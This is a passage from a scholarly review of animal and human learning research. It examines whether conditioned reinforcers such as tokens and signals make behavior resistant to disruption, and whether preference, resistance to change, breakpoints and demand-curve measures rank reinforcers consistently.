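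More frequent tokens did not reliably make the pigeons peck faster. In the first part of the experiment, they pecked faster at the color with fewer tokens. After Thrailkill swapped the colors, there was no reliable difference. Part of the problem was that once a token appeared, the pigeons often left the key and pecked the token until the component ended. As a result, they earned only about 3.8 tokens a minute in the rich component, where they could have earned up to 12, and 1.9 or fewer in the lean one.

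The resistance tests showed a small difference in favor of more frequent tokens. When Thrailkill fed the pigeons 12% of their body weight before each session, eight of the nine kept up a larger proportion of their pecking in the rich component (p = 0.039). With 8% of body weight, six of the nine did so, and the difference was not reliable (p = 0.203). Session-by-session analyses showed no reliable difference in either test. A combined analysis of the two tests did show one, although one of the F values Thrailkill reports for it does not match its p value.

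Thrailkill calls this weak support for the idea that tokens strengthen behavior. The support may be even weaker than that. In the first test, the pigeons had been pecking more slowly in the rich component, and earlier research suggests that slow responding is slightly more persistent, other things being equal. Birds with a larger difference in tokens also showed a larger difference in resistance, but that relation disappeared when Thrailkill left out one extreme pigeon.

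The main difficulty is that every token could be exchanged for the same amount of food, so a color that came with twice as many tokens also led to twice as much food within a minute or so. Thrailkill removed the food from the components but did not equalize the amount that followed each one. The experiment improves on the 1981 chains because slower pecking did not delay the exchange period. But like those chains, it does not show whether the tokens or the food that followed them made the pecking persist.

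Experiments with children have compared tokens with food directly, and which reward made behavior harder to disrupt depended on the disruptor. Craig and colleagues describe one by Vargo and Ringdahl, in which preschoolers traced letters or strung beads for food in one component and for tokens they could exchange for food in another. The children liked the two rewards equally well. They kept up more of the work that had earned tokens when the experimenters stopped the rewards or played a movie, but more of the work that had earned food when they received rewards before the session.

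In a later experiment by Leon and colleagues, children with developmental disabilities had to wait longer and longer for their rewards, and their work for food persisted more than their work for tokens, but the experimenters had not checked whether the children simply preferred food. These comparisons do not vary the quality of a conditioned reinforcer while keeping the food the same, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a better token produces more persistence. They do suggest that a ranking of reinforcers by resistance to disruption might change with the type of disruptor.

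### Adding or removing a signal during the test

These experiments all compare components with different histories, but an experimenter can also change the conditioned reinforcer itself at the start of the test. Bell, Gomez and Kessler (2008), in *Signals, resistance to change, and conditioned reinforcement in a multiple schedule*, trained pigeons with three components. In each one, a peck after a variable interval started a fixed delay to food. A signal filled the delay in two components, while in the third the key looked the same during the interval and the delay.

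During the tests, which used extinction and free food between components, Bell and colleagues removed the signal from only one of the two signaled components and added it to the component that had never had one. If the signal had been supporting the behavior, removing it should have made pecking decline faster, but it made almost no difference except in one block of sessions with free food. Adding the signal to the third component significantly increased pecking there, even though disruptors normally reduce pecking.

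Bell and colleagues conclude that the signal acted as a conditioned reinforcer. They argue against generalization decrement, the alternative explanation that pecking declines because the test looks different from training. If that were right, adding an unfamiliar signal to a component should have reduced pecking, but it increased pecking.

The increase is good evidence that the signal could reinforce pecking. Adding the signal was more like a new-response test than a test of resistance, because the pigeons began to receive it for pecking in a component where they had not received it before. But the increase does not show that a history with the signal had made pecking more persistent, and the result of removing the signal suggests that it had not.

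An experiment on observing by Shahan and Jimenez-Gomez supports this distinction. As Hayashi describes it, they stopped the primary reinforcer but let observing responses continue to produce the signals. The animals kept observing, and did so longer where the signal had been more valuable. A better conditioned reinforcer can evidently sustain behavior for a time after the primary reinforcer stops, as long as the behavior still produces the signal. Momentum theory's claim about food is stronger: a history of frequent food in a situation makes behavior there more persistent even after the food is gone.

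### Whether a signal's value spreads to its surroundings

The value of Shahan and Podlesnik's signals did not affect resistance. One explanation they offer is that the signals increase observing by some means other than reinforcement. In *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, Shahan (2010) cited the resistance results as one reason to doubt that conditioned reinforcers strengthen behavior at all. If they don't, the signpost account is a possible alternative.

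The other explanation is that the signal is a conditioned reinforcer but the test can miss its effect. In momentum theory, resistance to disruption depends on the stimulus that stays on throughout a component, such as the color of a key. Food makes behavior persist because the pigeon associates that color with food. For a signal to have the same effect, the pigeon would have to associate the color with the signal, and the signal's value would have to pass to the color. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning because the color gets its value from another learned stimulus instead of directly from food. If the value stays with the signal, the signal can reinforce the responses that produce it without making other behavior in the component more persistent.

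Food in the component could make such a transfer harder to detect. In the observing experiments, the pigeons could associate the color directly with food, and this stronger association may have masked a weaker one with the signal. Thrailkill's small effect fits that idea, since tokens were the only reinforcers available while the key was red or green, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the color with more tokens led to more food.

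The choice between the two explanations affects how much the equal-food experiments count against conditioned reinforcement. Observing responses became more frequent when they produced a more valuable signal, so the signals met the usual criterion for a reinforcer. One can conclude that they did not *strengthen* observing only by accepting resistance to change as the measure of strength. Someone who doubts that a signal's value spreads to the whole component can accept all the results and still hold that the signals were effective reinforcers.

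A change to Thrailkill's procedure could help settle the question. Pigeons would earn four times as many tokens with one color as with the other, but each of those tokens could be exchanged for only a quarter as much food. The total food would then be equal for the two colors, and it would still come at a different time from the tokens. If pecking were more persistent with the more frequent tokens, the food could not explain the difference. If pecking were no more persistent, the experimenter could not argue that food in the same component had hidden the effect.

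## Do preference and resistance to change measure the same thing?

Nevin and Grace hold that preference and resistance to change agree when they apply to the same situation. On their account, an animal should prefer to enter whichever situation makes its behavior harder to disrupt, because both effects come from what it has learned about the reinforcers there. The two measures seemed to disagree in Hayashi's experiments, but the birds chose between brief samples, while the food that made their pecking persist came from whole components.

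### The case for a single construct

Nevin and Grace extend the comparison with physics. One can compare the masses of two stones by pushing them equally hard and seeing how much each one moves, or by weighing them. Both methods always rank the stones in the same order. Nevin and Grace liken disrupting behavior to pushing a stone, and measuring preference to weighing it, because preference shows how strongly a situation attracts the animal.

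The analogy proves nothing about pigeons, but it leads to a prediction. If two situations provide food at rates r₁ and r₂, then

relative value = (r₁/r₂)^a

relative resistance = (r₁/r₂)^b

The first equation comes from Grace's contextual choice model, with the effect of the initial links removed, and the second from momentum theory. In the two-component experiments that Nevin's laboratory had run since 1965, b was about 0.35, so four times as much food made responding about 1.6 times as resistant to change. If both equations hold, relative resistance equals relative value raised to the power b/a. One measure may therefore be more sensitive than the other, but both must rank any two situations in the same order.

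More frequent food, larger amounts and shorter delays generally raise both preference and resistance to change in pigeons. Cases with about equal rates of food are more telling. Nevin and Grace cite a 1998 experiment in which one schedule had a brief, unsignaled delay between the effective peck and the food. Every pigeon preferred the schedule with immediate food, and pecking was also more resistant on that schedule. Birds with stronger preferences tended to show larger differences in resistance. In *Pavlovian contingencies and resistance to change in multiple schedules of reinforcement*, Bell (1999) also found that an unsignaled delay made responding less resistant, and choice probes agreed with the resistance tests.

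Results are similar for schedules that reinforce slow responding. Pigeons prefer them to schedules that reinforce fast responding, and they usually make behavior more resistant to change. When Nevin tested preference in birds from an earlier resistance experiment, the birds that had shown the clearest difference in resistance also had the strongest preference.

Resistance changed even though the amounts of food signaled were similar, which counts against the claim that resistance depends only on how much food a stimulus signals. But the results support the claim that preference and resistance have a common source, because both changed in the same direction.

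### Deviations that go together

Grace and Nevin (1997), in *On the relation between preference and resistance to change*, measured both in the same pigeons on the same day. Half of each session was a concurrent-chains test. Pecks at two white side keys led to one of two variable-interval schedules (the terminal links) on the center key, which turned red or green to signal which schedule was in force. The other half was a multiple schedule, in which the same two schedules appeared on the center key with the same colors, but the pigeon did not choose between them. Grace and Nevin made the two terminal links occur equally often, so differences in their frequency could not affect preference.

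Once the pigeons' behavior was stable, free food arrived during the blackouts between components of the multiple schedule. For each bird, relative resistance was the logarithm of

(Bx₁/B₀₁) / (Bx₂/B₀₂)

where B₀ and Bx are again the response rates before and during disruption. Suppose a pigeon keeps 80% of its pecking at red and 40% at green. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.30. A positive number means that pecking at red was more resistant, and a negative number means that pecking at green was.

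Four pigeons went through eight conditions with different pairs of delays that always added up to the same total. Preference and relative resistance both followed power functions of the relative rate of food, as the equations predict.

By itself, this is fairly weak evidence that preference and resistance measure the same thing. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a tape measure and a vocabulary test measure different things. Similarly, the rate of food might affect preference and resistance through two separate processes. A correlation between height and vocabulary among children of the same age would be more interesting, because age could not explain it.

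Grace and Nevin made the equivalent comparison by testing whether the two measures' departures from their fitted functions were correlated. When a pigeon preferred red more than the food rates predicted, its pecking at red also tended to be more resistant to change than predicted. Across the four birds the correlation was +0.52 (p < 0.003), meaning the departures shared about a quarter of their variance. Random error in either measure would lower the correlation, so the true relation may be stronger.

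Such a correlation could arise in other ways. A pigeon might like red for reasons unrelated to its training, and so both choose red more often and keep pecking at it longer. Or the power function might be slightly the wrong shape, so that both measures deviate from it in the same conditions. Neither possibility would explain the results with delayed food, but both make the correlation less conclusive than it looks, as does the small sample of four pigeons.

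### The same schedule beside a richer or leaner one

*The uncertain domain of resistance to change* (Williams and Bell, 2000), a commentary on Nevin and Grace's article, objects that the two measures sometimes give opposite results. It refers to a procedure that Belke published in 1992 and to unpublished resistance tests that Bell added to it.

The full experiment used eight pigeons. Two 90-second components alternated, with a minute between them in which pecks had no effect. Each component offered two keys at once. The lean component paired a VI 40-second schedule with a VI 80-second schedule, and the rich component paired another VI 40-second schedule with a VI 20-second schedule. One VI 40 key was red and the other green, with the colors reversed for half of the birds.

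The two VI 40 keys each offered about 90 food deliveries an hour, but the lean component offered 135 in total and the rich one 270. If resistance depends on all the food in a situation, pecking at the VI 40 key should have been more resistant to change in the rich component. If preference follows resistance, the pigeons should also have preferred that key.

After 30 to 41 training sessions, the experimenters lit the two VI 40 keys together 16 times, for ten seconds each time, and gave no food for pecks at either. Seven of the eight pigeons pecked more at the key from the lean component. The experimenters then tried three disruptors, with more baseline training between them. The disruptors were feeding the birds 20, 40 and finally 60 grams before the session, giving free food between components every 20 and then every 10 seconds on average, and stopping the food altogether.

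| Measure | VI 40 key from the lean component | VI 40 key from the rich component |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pecks per minute | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Average share of pecks in choice probes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Resistance to free food between components | Lower | Higher |
| Resistance to feeding before the session | Similar | Similar |
| Resistance to extinction | No clear order | No clear order |

Free food produced the clearest disagreement with choice. It reduced pecking substantially more on both keys of the lean component than on either key of the rich one. Feeding before the session reduced *total* pecking less in the rich component, although the effect of component narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The reduction hardly differed between the two VI 40 keys. In extinction, pecking on all four schedules fell below a fifth of its baseline by the fifth session, and the curves crossed. The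 experimenters found a clearer relation with the rate of food when they left out the first extinction session, in which the birds may have been reacting to the change itself.

So the VI 40 keys ranked clearly in the opposite order to choice under only one of the three disruptors. But the preferred key did not rank higher under any of them, as it would have if the tests agreed. Momentum theory predicted the result with free food. It did not predict the preference for the lean component's key, at least when combined with Nevin and Grace's view of preference.

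### Do choice probes measure habits?

Nevin and Grace replied that the problem was the probe. A pigeon learns to spend most of its time on a VI 40 key when the other key is VI 80, but to make short visits to a VI 40 key when the other key is VI 20. When the two VI 40 keys appear together, the pigeon may, out of habit, stay on the one that was paired with VI 80 and quickly leave the one that was paired with VI 20. Nevin and Grace suggested using the components as terminal links in concurrent chains instead, and expected pigeons to prefer the rich component.

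That test would not settle the disagreement, although they are probably right about what the pigeons would do. A pigeon that enters the rich component gets a VI 20 key as well as a VI 40 key, so it could prefer the component without caring about the VI 40 key. The resistance measure applies to the whole component, whereas the probe tests only one of its keys, so the two can differ even if both are accurate.

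The evidence on habits is mixed. *Changeover behavior and preference in concurrent schedules* repeated Belke's procedure but, in one experiment, added a signal that showed when food was ready on the VI 20 key. This hardly changed how much food the pigeons got, but they pecked the VI 20 key only when the signal was on and spent the rest of the time on the VI 40 key beside it. In the probes, they strongly preferred the VI 40 key that had been beside the VI 20 key, the opposite of the usual result. Habit would explain this reversal, but so would learning about food. The VI 20 key never produced food without the signal, which may have made the VI 40 key beside it more attractive by comparison.

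Experimenters can also vary habits of staying and leaving directly with a changeover delay, a short period after a pigeon switches keys in which pecks cannot produce food. Longer delays make pigeons stay longer on each key. McDevitt and Bell (2013), in *Effects of changeover delay on response allocation during probe tests*, trained keys with long or short delays and then offered them in new pairs. The pigeons made 78% of their choices for the long-delay key when both keys were VI 40, and 61% when both were VI 80. They showed no systematic preference between a VI 40 key with a short delay and a VI 80 key with a long delay, although the VI 40 key had signaled food twice as often.

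That result strongly supports carryover, but it conflicts with a similar 1999 experiment in which the delay made no difference and pigeons preferred whichever key had signaled more food. The reason for the conflict is unclear, but an experimenter can't assume that choices in a probe are free of carried-over habits.

Other results are hard to explain by habit alone. In 1989 Williams and Royalty trained pigeons with VI 20 beside VI 120 in one component and VI 60 beside VI 80 in the other. Within their components, the VI 60 key received 56% of the pecks and the VI 120 key received 14%. If these shares had carried over to the probes, the pigeons would have made 56/70, or 80%, of their pecks on the VI 60 key when it appeared with the VI 120 key, and by the same calculation 67% on the VI 20 key when it appeared with the VI 80 key. They actually made 52% on the VI 60 key and 82% on the VI 20 key,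 so they showed almost no preference in the probe where habit predicted the stronger one.

Williams later used separate trials in which the pigeon made a single peck, with several seconds between trials, which left little opportunity to learn how long to stay on a key. One component offered two keys with payoff probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, and the other offered one key with a probability of 0.10. In probes the pigeons strongly preferred the 0.20 key to the 0.10 key, and the 0.10 key to the 0.05 key. The 0.20 and 0.05 keys had appeared in the same component, with the same total food, so choice must have reflected something about each key. Nobody had tested resistance to change after this kind of training, so it remains unclear whether pecking at these two keys would have been equally resistant.

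The most direct reply came from Podlesnik, Jimenez-Gomez and Shahan (2013), in *Are preference and resistance to change convergent expressions of stimulus value?*. They again used two equal VI schedules, one beside a richer alternative and the other beside a leaner one. They measured preference in probes and tested resistance with feeding before the session, food between components and extinction. Preference and resistance were again opposed. They also varied how much food the alternatives provided across conditions, and found that only preference was related to baseline response rates to the two target stimuli. They conclude that preference in probes may reflect baseline response rates more than conditioned value, and that resistance is the better measure of value.

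The relation with baseline rates would also appear if a key's value affected both how fast the animals pecked it and how often they chose it, so it does not prove their conclusion. In the eight-pigeon experiment, baseline rates of 76.7 and 51.4 alone would give a preference of 0.60, and the pigeons' average preference was 0.70. Their measure of resistance also had a problem. According to momentum theory, changing the food from the alternatives should have changed relative resistance, but it had no systematic effect beyond the difference already present in the first condition.

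Defenders of a single construct also cannot dismiss all probe results, because some of their own evidence comes from a probe. Nevin and Grace count Williams's 1991 contrast experiment in their favor. In its probe, pigeons preferred the target that came before a richer schedule, which agrees with an earlier experiment in which such a target produced more resistant responding. Bell's result with delayed food also came from a probe. The objection to probes is more reasonable if it applies only after training with two keys at once, when pigeons can learn how long to stay on each.

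### Changing the wait before a stimulus

Longer initial links weaken preference. If preference and resistance reflect the same construct, longer initial links might also shrink the difference in resistance. But they might not if the longer wait changes only how strongly value affects choice, as Grace assumes in his contextual choice model. Nevin had found in 1992 that relative resistance in multiple schedules was about the same whether components were two seconds or two minutes apart.

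Podlesnik, Jimenez-Gomez and colleagues (2011) tested this in three experiments with pigeons, reported in *Temporal context, preference, and resistance to change*. In all three, longer initial links weakened preference as usual. In the first, the disruptor was free food during the initial links, and relative resistance changed in the opposite direction to preference, as it had in an earlier experiment with rats. However, longer initial links also allowed more free food, so the disruption was not equal across link lengths.

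In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the free food with feeding before the session. The opposite relation disappeared, but the terminal-link food rates also no longer affected resistance, so longer initial links had no difference in resistance to reduce. In the third experiment, the researchers made the two food rates more unequal. Longer initial links then reduced both the preference for the richer terminal link and the difference in resistance.

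The third result supports Nevin and Grace on whether the two measures agree, but it needs explaining. On their view resistance expresses value, so if a longer wait brings the resistance of two terminal links closer together, it may bring their values closer together too. The contextual choice model assumes that it does not. Such a change in value would fit delay reduction better.

In a later model by Grace, context affects learning itself. *Preference, resistance to change, and the cumulative decision model* (Grace, 2018) proposes that an animal compares each outcome with a criterion, the average value of outcomes in the current context. If food has been arriving after about 20 seconds, a 10-second wait is better than the criterion and should count in favor of the stimulus that signaled it, while a 40-second wait should count against its stimulus. The model is called cumulative because preference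 builds up from many such comparisons.

Grace applied the model to the experiments on preference and resistance by Nevin, Grace and colleagues from 1997 to 2002, and to more recent ones. The model accounted well for both measures. It also predicted that the rate and amount of food would have more effect when components lasted a constant time, as experiments had found. The parts of preference and resistance that it did not explain were again positively correlated. Because a different model left the same pattern, the 1997 correlation is less likely to have come from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. Grace considers the learning process a plausible explanation of how differences in resistance develop, though some questions remain open.

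### Rewards that change one measure and not the other

Several kinds of reward have a large effect on preference and little or no effect on resistance. Pigeons strongly prefer a variable-interval schedule, in which the time until food becomes available varies, to a fixed-interval schedule with the same average time. Mandell confirmed this preference in 1980 but found no difference in resistance. Nevin and Grace point out that pigeons on a fixed-interval schedule first pause and then peck rapidly, so a change in the average rate may not show how resistant the whole pattern is.

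Takahashi (2000), in *Preference and resistance to change do not always covary*, also argues that the theory fails to explain why animals prefer a single interval to one divided into stages. Nobody had compared resistance to change in these two arrangements, so no disagreement between preference and resistance had been shown. Takahashi doubts the methods used to compare the two measures as well.

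A better-known difficulty concerns extinction. Animals respond more to a stimulus that signaled food for every response than to one that signaled it for only some responses. But they stop sooner in extinction if every response used to produce food. Nevin and Grace explain this by adding a term to the momentum equation for how different the situation looks without food:

log(Bx/B₀) = −x(c + dr)/r^b

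Here x is the time in extinction, r is the earlier rate of food per hour, c is the effect of ending the connection between response and food, and d is the effect of the changed situation. Fitting the equation to one earlier experiment, with c fixed at 1, gave estimates of 0.001 for d and 0.35 for b. Responding declines faster when the fraction (c + dr)/r^b is larger. With these estimates, the fraction is 0.25 after training with 60 food deliveries an hour, 0.17 after 500, and 0.27 after 4,000. The equation therefore predicts that responding becomes more persistent as food becomes more frequent, up to about 540 deliveries an hour, and less persistent beyond that.

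This equation would reconcile the two measures, but it rests on little data. Nevin and Grace fitted four adjustable parameters to nine measurements, from schedules with only two rates of food, and the prediction for continuous food lies far outside that range. They also acknowledge that the effect of the changed situation should wear off with time. If they are right, extinction is a poor way to compare stimuli that signal very different amounts of food, and any disagreement between extinction and preference results needs checking with another disruptor, such as a meal before the session.

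The other disruptors have their own problems when rewards differ in kind. Podlesnik (2008), in *Preference, Resistance to Change, and Qualitatively Different Reinforcers*, trained rats to press levers for different foods. Free access to one of the foods reduced pressing most where pressing earned that food. Free food would therefore have biased the comparison, so Podlesnik used extinction in the remaining experiments. When the rewards were food pellets and a sugar solution, the kind of reward changed the rats' preference and response rates but not their relative resistance to extinction.

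Podlesnik's last experiment varied both the rate and the kind of food. Preference consistently followed both, while resistance to extinction consistently followed neither. Food rate usually does affect resistance, so the extinction test was probably not very sensitive in these rats. The result would be stronger evidence that preference and resistance measure different things if resistance had followed rate but not kind.

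Costa and colleagues found something closer to that pattern in people. In their first experiment, three students earned 0.05 reais per reinforcer with one button color and 0.50 with another. In the second, two other students received coins worth 0.05 or 1 real, and two more received one snack or three. When the students had to press much harder, their resistance to the change did not differ systematically between the smaller and larger rewards.

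The researchers gave the four students from the second experiment rewards of equal size on VI 10-second and VI 100-second schedules, each paired with a color. The students got about 80 to 90 rewards per session on the first schedule and about nine on the second. This time their responding was generally more resistant to change with the more frequent rewards, though the difference was slight for one student and appeared only in the last two of four sessions for another. When all four worked for points exchangeable for money, the difference appeared in every session except one student's first.

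With the same people and the same disruptor, a tenfold difference in reward rate affected resistance to change, but a twentyfold difference in coin value did not. Most students would presumably choose a one-real coin over a five-centavo coin, in which case preference would depend on reward size and resistance would not. But Costa and colleagues did not measure choice, and the students had responded about equally fast for small and large rewards, so the difference in size may have had little effect on anything they did in the task. Frequency may also matter for a separate reason, since a color that comes with 85 rewards gives a person many more chances to associate the two than a color that comes with nine.

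### Pecks that produce a stimulus

Almost all of these resistance tests measured responses made while a stimulus was present. Grace and Nevin measured preference by the pecks that produced red or green, and resistance by disrupting pecks for food on a key that was already one of those colors. The agreement they found is therefore between two kinds of behavior. If a pigeon works harder to produce red than green, its pecking for food on a red key is likely to be harder to disrupt than its pecking on a green one.

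The pecks that *produce* red may still be no harder to disrupt, and those are the pecks that matter for judging red as a conditioned reinforcer. When Shahan and Podlesnik made a signal more valuable while keeping the food similar, the pecks that produced it were no more persistent.

Both findings can be true, because preference may predict how well food-earning behavior resists disruption once a stimulus is on but be a poor predictor of how well an animal keeps working to turn the stimulus on. The eight-pigeon experiment cannot test this possibility because both of its measures concerned keys that were already lit. To test it, an experimenter would have to offer two terminal links that lead to the same food but differ in preference, and then disrupt the initial-link pecks that produce each one.

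## Do rising prices and free choice rank tokens in the same order?

Another way to test a conditioned reinforcer is to raise its price, the number of pecks required to earn it. If a pigeon will peck 200 times for one token but only 50 times for another, the first token seems to be worth more. In *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) gave six pigeons three kinds of token, raised the price of each, and later let the birds choose between them.

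The pigeons earned tokens by pecking a touchscreen, then pecked a token to exchange it. Green tokens bought food, red tokens bought water, and white tokens bought either. A white token, like money, is a generalized conditioned reinforcer, one the animal has associated with more than one primary reinforcer. Skinner argued in 1953 that generalized reinforcers should be more effective than specific ones because they depend less on any single need, since an animal that isn't hungry may still be thirsty.

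### Measuring demand

In the first phase, the birds could earn only one kind of token per session. A token cost 1 peck at first, then 5, 15, 30 and so on, through a series that ran up to 1,500. The number of tokens a bird earned at each price makes up its demand curve. Tan and Hackenberg fitted the curves with an equation that Hursh and Silberberg published in 2008:

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

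Q is the number of tokens earned in a session and C is the price in pecks. Q₀ is consumption at the lowest price, k sets the range over which consumption can fall, and α measures sensitivity to price, so a bird with a larger α cuts back sooner as the price rises.

With the average values for food tokens (Q₀ = 721, α = 5.22 × 10⁻⁶, k = 3.27), the equation gives about 477 tokens at 15 pecks each, 198 at 50 pecks and 68 at 100 pecks, for totals of about 7,200, 9,900 and 6,800 pecks. As the price rises, the bird at first pecks more in total to maintain its intake, and then pecks less. The price at which total pecking peaks is a measure of *price tolerance*.

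In the second phase, the number of pecks required for a token rose after every token within a session. The first token required about 8 pecks, the twentieth about 47 and the fortieth about 242. A bird's *breakpoint* is the last requirement it completed before the session ended.

In the third phase, the birds could choose between two kinds of token that each required the same number of pecks. That number rose every three sessions. Tan and Hackenberg counted how many tokens of each kind the birds earned.

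| Measure (average of six birds) | Food tokens | Generalized tokens | Water tokens | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the lowest price | 721 | 1,009 | 91 | Generalized, food, water |
| Sensitivity to price (α, in millionths) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 18.3 | Food, generalized, water (least sensitive first) |
| Price tolerance | 331 | 215 | 99 | Food, generalized, water |
| Breakpoint | 280 | 207 | 214 | No reliable difference |
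| Pairwise choice | Chosen over both others | Chosen over water | Chosen over neither | Food, generalized, water |

### Which measures predicted choice?

Sensitivity to price (α) and price tolerance both rank the tokens in the same order as choice. This counts as only one success because, in this equation, α and k determine price tolerance. Tan and Hackenberg used the same k for all three of a bird's tokens, so a token with a lower α must have a higher price tolerance.

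Consumption at the lowest price did not predict choice. When only one kind of token was available, five of the six birds earned more white tokens than green ones at the lowest price, but they earned more green ones when both kinds were available.

Breakpoints were highest on average for food tokens, which the birds also preferred, but they did not distinguish generalized tokens from water tokens. Two birds had higher breakpoints for water than for food. The averages also exaggerate the differences, because the price was rising steeply by the time the birds reached their breakpoints. Under the pricing rule, going from a breakpoint of 207 to one of 280 takes only about four more tokens.

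Within each kind of token, birds with a higher price tolerance tended to have higher breakpoints. The rank correlations were 0.66 for food, 0.60 for water and 0.31 for generalized tokens, and none was statistically significant. With six birds, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated.

Units are also a problem, because the price-tolerance figures are based on the number of pecks needed to earn 1% of what the bird took at the lowest price, not on pecks per token. Tan and Hackenberg expressed price this way because a food token bought 4.5 seconds' access to pellets and a water token bought about half a milliliter, so the numbers of tokens are not comparable. For a bird that took 700 food tokens at the lowest price, 1% is seven tokens, and a tolerance of 331 means about 47 pecks for each.

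Converting each bird's figure back into pecks per token gives average price tolerances of about 114 for water, 72 for food and 27 for generalized tokens. This changes the ranking, putting water first and generalized tokens last. The converted figures don't predict breakpoints any better than the original ones, even though breakpoints are also measured in pecks per token. Comparing three pairs of tokens for each of six birds gives 18 comparisons. The token with the higher price tolerance also had the higher breakpoint in 13 of them using the original figures and in 11 using the converted ones, while guessing would be right in about nine.

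The right unit depends on whether the question is how hard a bird will work for one more drink, which pecks per token show, or how hard it will work to protect its usual intake, which the adjusted price shows. Only the adjusted price ranked the tokens in the same order as the birds' choices.

### What else is on offer

The pigeons' choices reflected their daily need for both food and water, as well as which token they valued more. Apart from occasional supplements, all their food and water in this phase had to come from the session. According to the fitted curves, at the lowest price they took about 619 food tokens and 161 water tokens when those two were available. With food and generalized tokens, they took about 555 food tokens and 181 generalized tokens. They used the generalized tokens much as they had used the water tokens, and exchanged most of them for water.

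When the birds could earn water tokens (red) or generalized tokens (white), they took about 150 red tokens and 921 white ones, and exchanged most of the white ones for food. Their price tolerance for white tokens was 237 in this pairing, but only 55 for the same white tokens when food tokens were available.

Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy more of one when the other's price rises, as with tea and coffee. The goods are complements if people buy less, as with soup and crackers, and independent if people buy the same amount. Food and water are usually complements for pigeons and rats. A generalized token can substitute for either, so its rank depends on what the animal can't get by other means. The preference for food tokens over generalized ones may therefore mean only that a pigeon needs more deliveries of food than of water.

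Andrade and Hackenberg (2017), in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, tested substitution by raising only some token prices. Four pigeons could earn food tokens or generalized tokens on one wall and water tokens or generalized tokens on the opposite wall. The experimenters raised the price of both tokens on the food wall from 5 pecks to 50 (and to 100 for one bird). The pigeons then earned most of their tokens on the water wall, where generalized tokens still required 5 pecks, and exchanged those generalized tokens for food at the food wall. Across the conditions in which food or water prices rose, the pigeons earned only 18% fewer tokens than before, although some prices had increased at least tenfold.

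When every token required 5 pecks to earn, three of Andrade and Hackenberg's four pigeons preferred generalized tokens, unlike Tan and Hackenberg's birds. This may be partly because generalized tokens took less work to exchange. Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons exchanged a white token with a single peck at the food or water wall. Tan and Hackenberg's pigeons had to peck a white token and then peck again to select food or water, whereas a green or red token needed only one peck. Even a little extra work can matter when two options are otherwise equal, because animals tend to strongly favor the easier one. Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons may also have already preferred generalized tokens, since they had taken part in an earlier token experiment, by DeFulio et al. (2014), where most birds did.

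### Limits of the comparison

Tan and Hackenberg varied whether a bird learned about food or water tokens first, but every bird learned about generalized tokens last, because it had to learn what green and red meant before white could stand for both. The pairs in the choice phase also came in the same order for every bird. Practice or fatigue could therefore have changed how the generalized tokens ranked.

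The birds' deprivation also differed between tests. In the first two phases, they had free water at home when they worked for food tokens, free food when they worked for water tokens, and neither when they worked for generalized tokens. This could explain why they took so many white tokens at the lowest price, since they needed them for both food and water. In the choice phase they again had neither at home, so a change in rank between phases could come from the change in deprivation instead of the change in test.

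During the breakpoint sessions with generalized tokens, the pigeons drank so little that the experimenters increased each water delivery from about 0.5 to 0.9 milliliters. They also gave the birds 10 milliliters of water after any session in which they drank none. A white token could therefore be exchanged for more water than before, but the birds had less reason to work for it.

The tests may also have measured the value of food and water more than that of the tokens. Each token led to food or water almost at once, so Tan and Hackenberg could not separate its effect as a reinforcer from its effect as a signal. Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons worked at 78% of their previous rate when pecking no longer produced tokens but still led to food and water. Other signals for food and water remained, and the birds had free food and water at home. When tokens could no longer be exchanged for anything,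 the birds nearly stopped earning them within a few sessions, so even the generalized tokens had little value of their own.

### The debate over reinforcing efficacy

Researchers who study addictive drugs have faced the same problem when comparing drugs by their relative reinforcing efficacy. *Replacing Relative Reinforcing Efficacy with Behavioral Economic Demand Curves* (Johnson and Bickel, 2006) describes this as how strongly one reinforcer strengthens or maintains behavior compared with another. The idea is close to response strength, and it also implies that the usual tests (breakpoint, peak response rate and choice) should agree.

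*A Comparison of Measures of Relative Reinforcing Efficacy and Behavioral Economics* (Bickel and Madden, 1999) found that breakpoints and choice did not always rank cigarette puffs and money in the same order. Smokers had higher breakpoints for puffs. When choosing between the two, they preferred money if both rewards took little work and puffs if both took a lot.

Demand curves show how this can happen. Suppose a person will earn 200 coins or 100 puffs when each requires one response, but only 20 coins or 60 puffs when each requires 50. The two curves cross in between. A choice test would favor coins at the low price and puffs at the high price, and a breakpoint test would also favor puffs. On this account, each traditional test measures a different part of the curve, and the tests agree on which reward is stronger only if one curve lies above the other at every price.

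The account has had mixed success. Johnson and Bickel found that, for cigarettes and money, price tolerance and maximum output estimated from demand curves agreed with breakpoints and peak response rates. They could also predict preference. Madden, Smethells and colleagues then tested rats with food and water in *Tests of Behavioral-Economic Assessments of Relative Reinforcer Efficacy II* (2007). The rats' consumption of each reward when it was available alone predicted their choices better than chance. But only one of the four correlations that the account predicted between the curves and the traditional measures was significant. Adjusted curves, similar to those Tan and Hackenberg later used, did put breakpoints and peak response rates in the right order.

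In the pigeons, adjusted price tolerance predicted choice but not breakpoints. The crossing-curves account also fails at the lowest price. When each token type was available alone at that price, the birds earned more generalized tokens than food tokens, so they should have preferred generalized tokens, but they preferred food tokens. Tan and Hackenberg suggest that agreement between measures may depend on how the rewards interact. Cigarettes and money are roughly independent, so a smoker's demand for one changes little when the other is available. A pigeon's demand for white tokens changes greatly when green ones are available, which a curve measured with white tokens alone can't show.

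Even without a choice test, there seem to be at least two quantities to measure. According to *Use of the Exponential and Exponentiated Demand Equations*, rats take more saccharin than food when no work is needed but will work harder for food. Athamneh, Stein and colleagues reported in 2019 that smokers' breakpoints correlated with their sensitivity to price and their price tolerance, but not with how much they would smoke at the lowest price. Tan and Hackenberg conclude that treating reinforcing efficacy as a name for the set of measures may be more useful than treating it as their single cause.

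### Breakpoints and persistence

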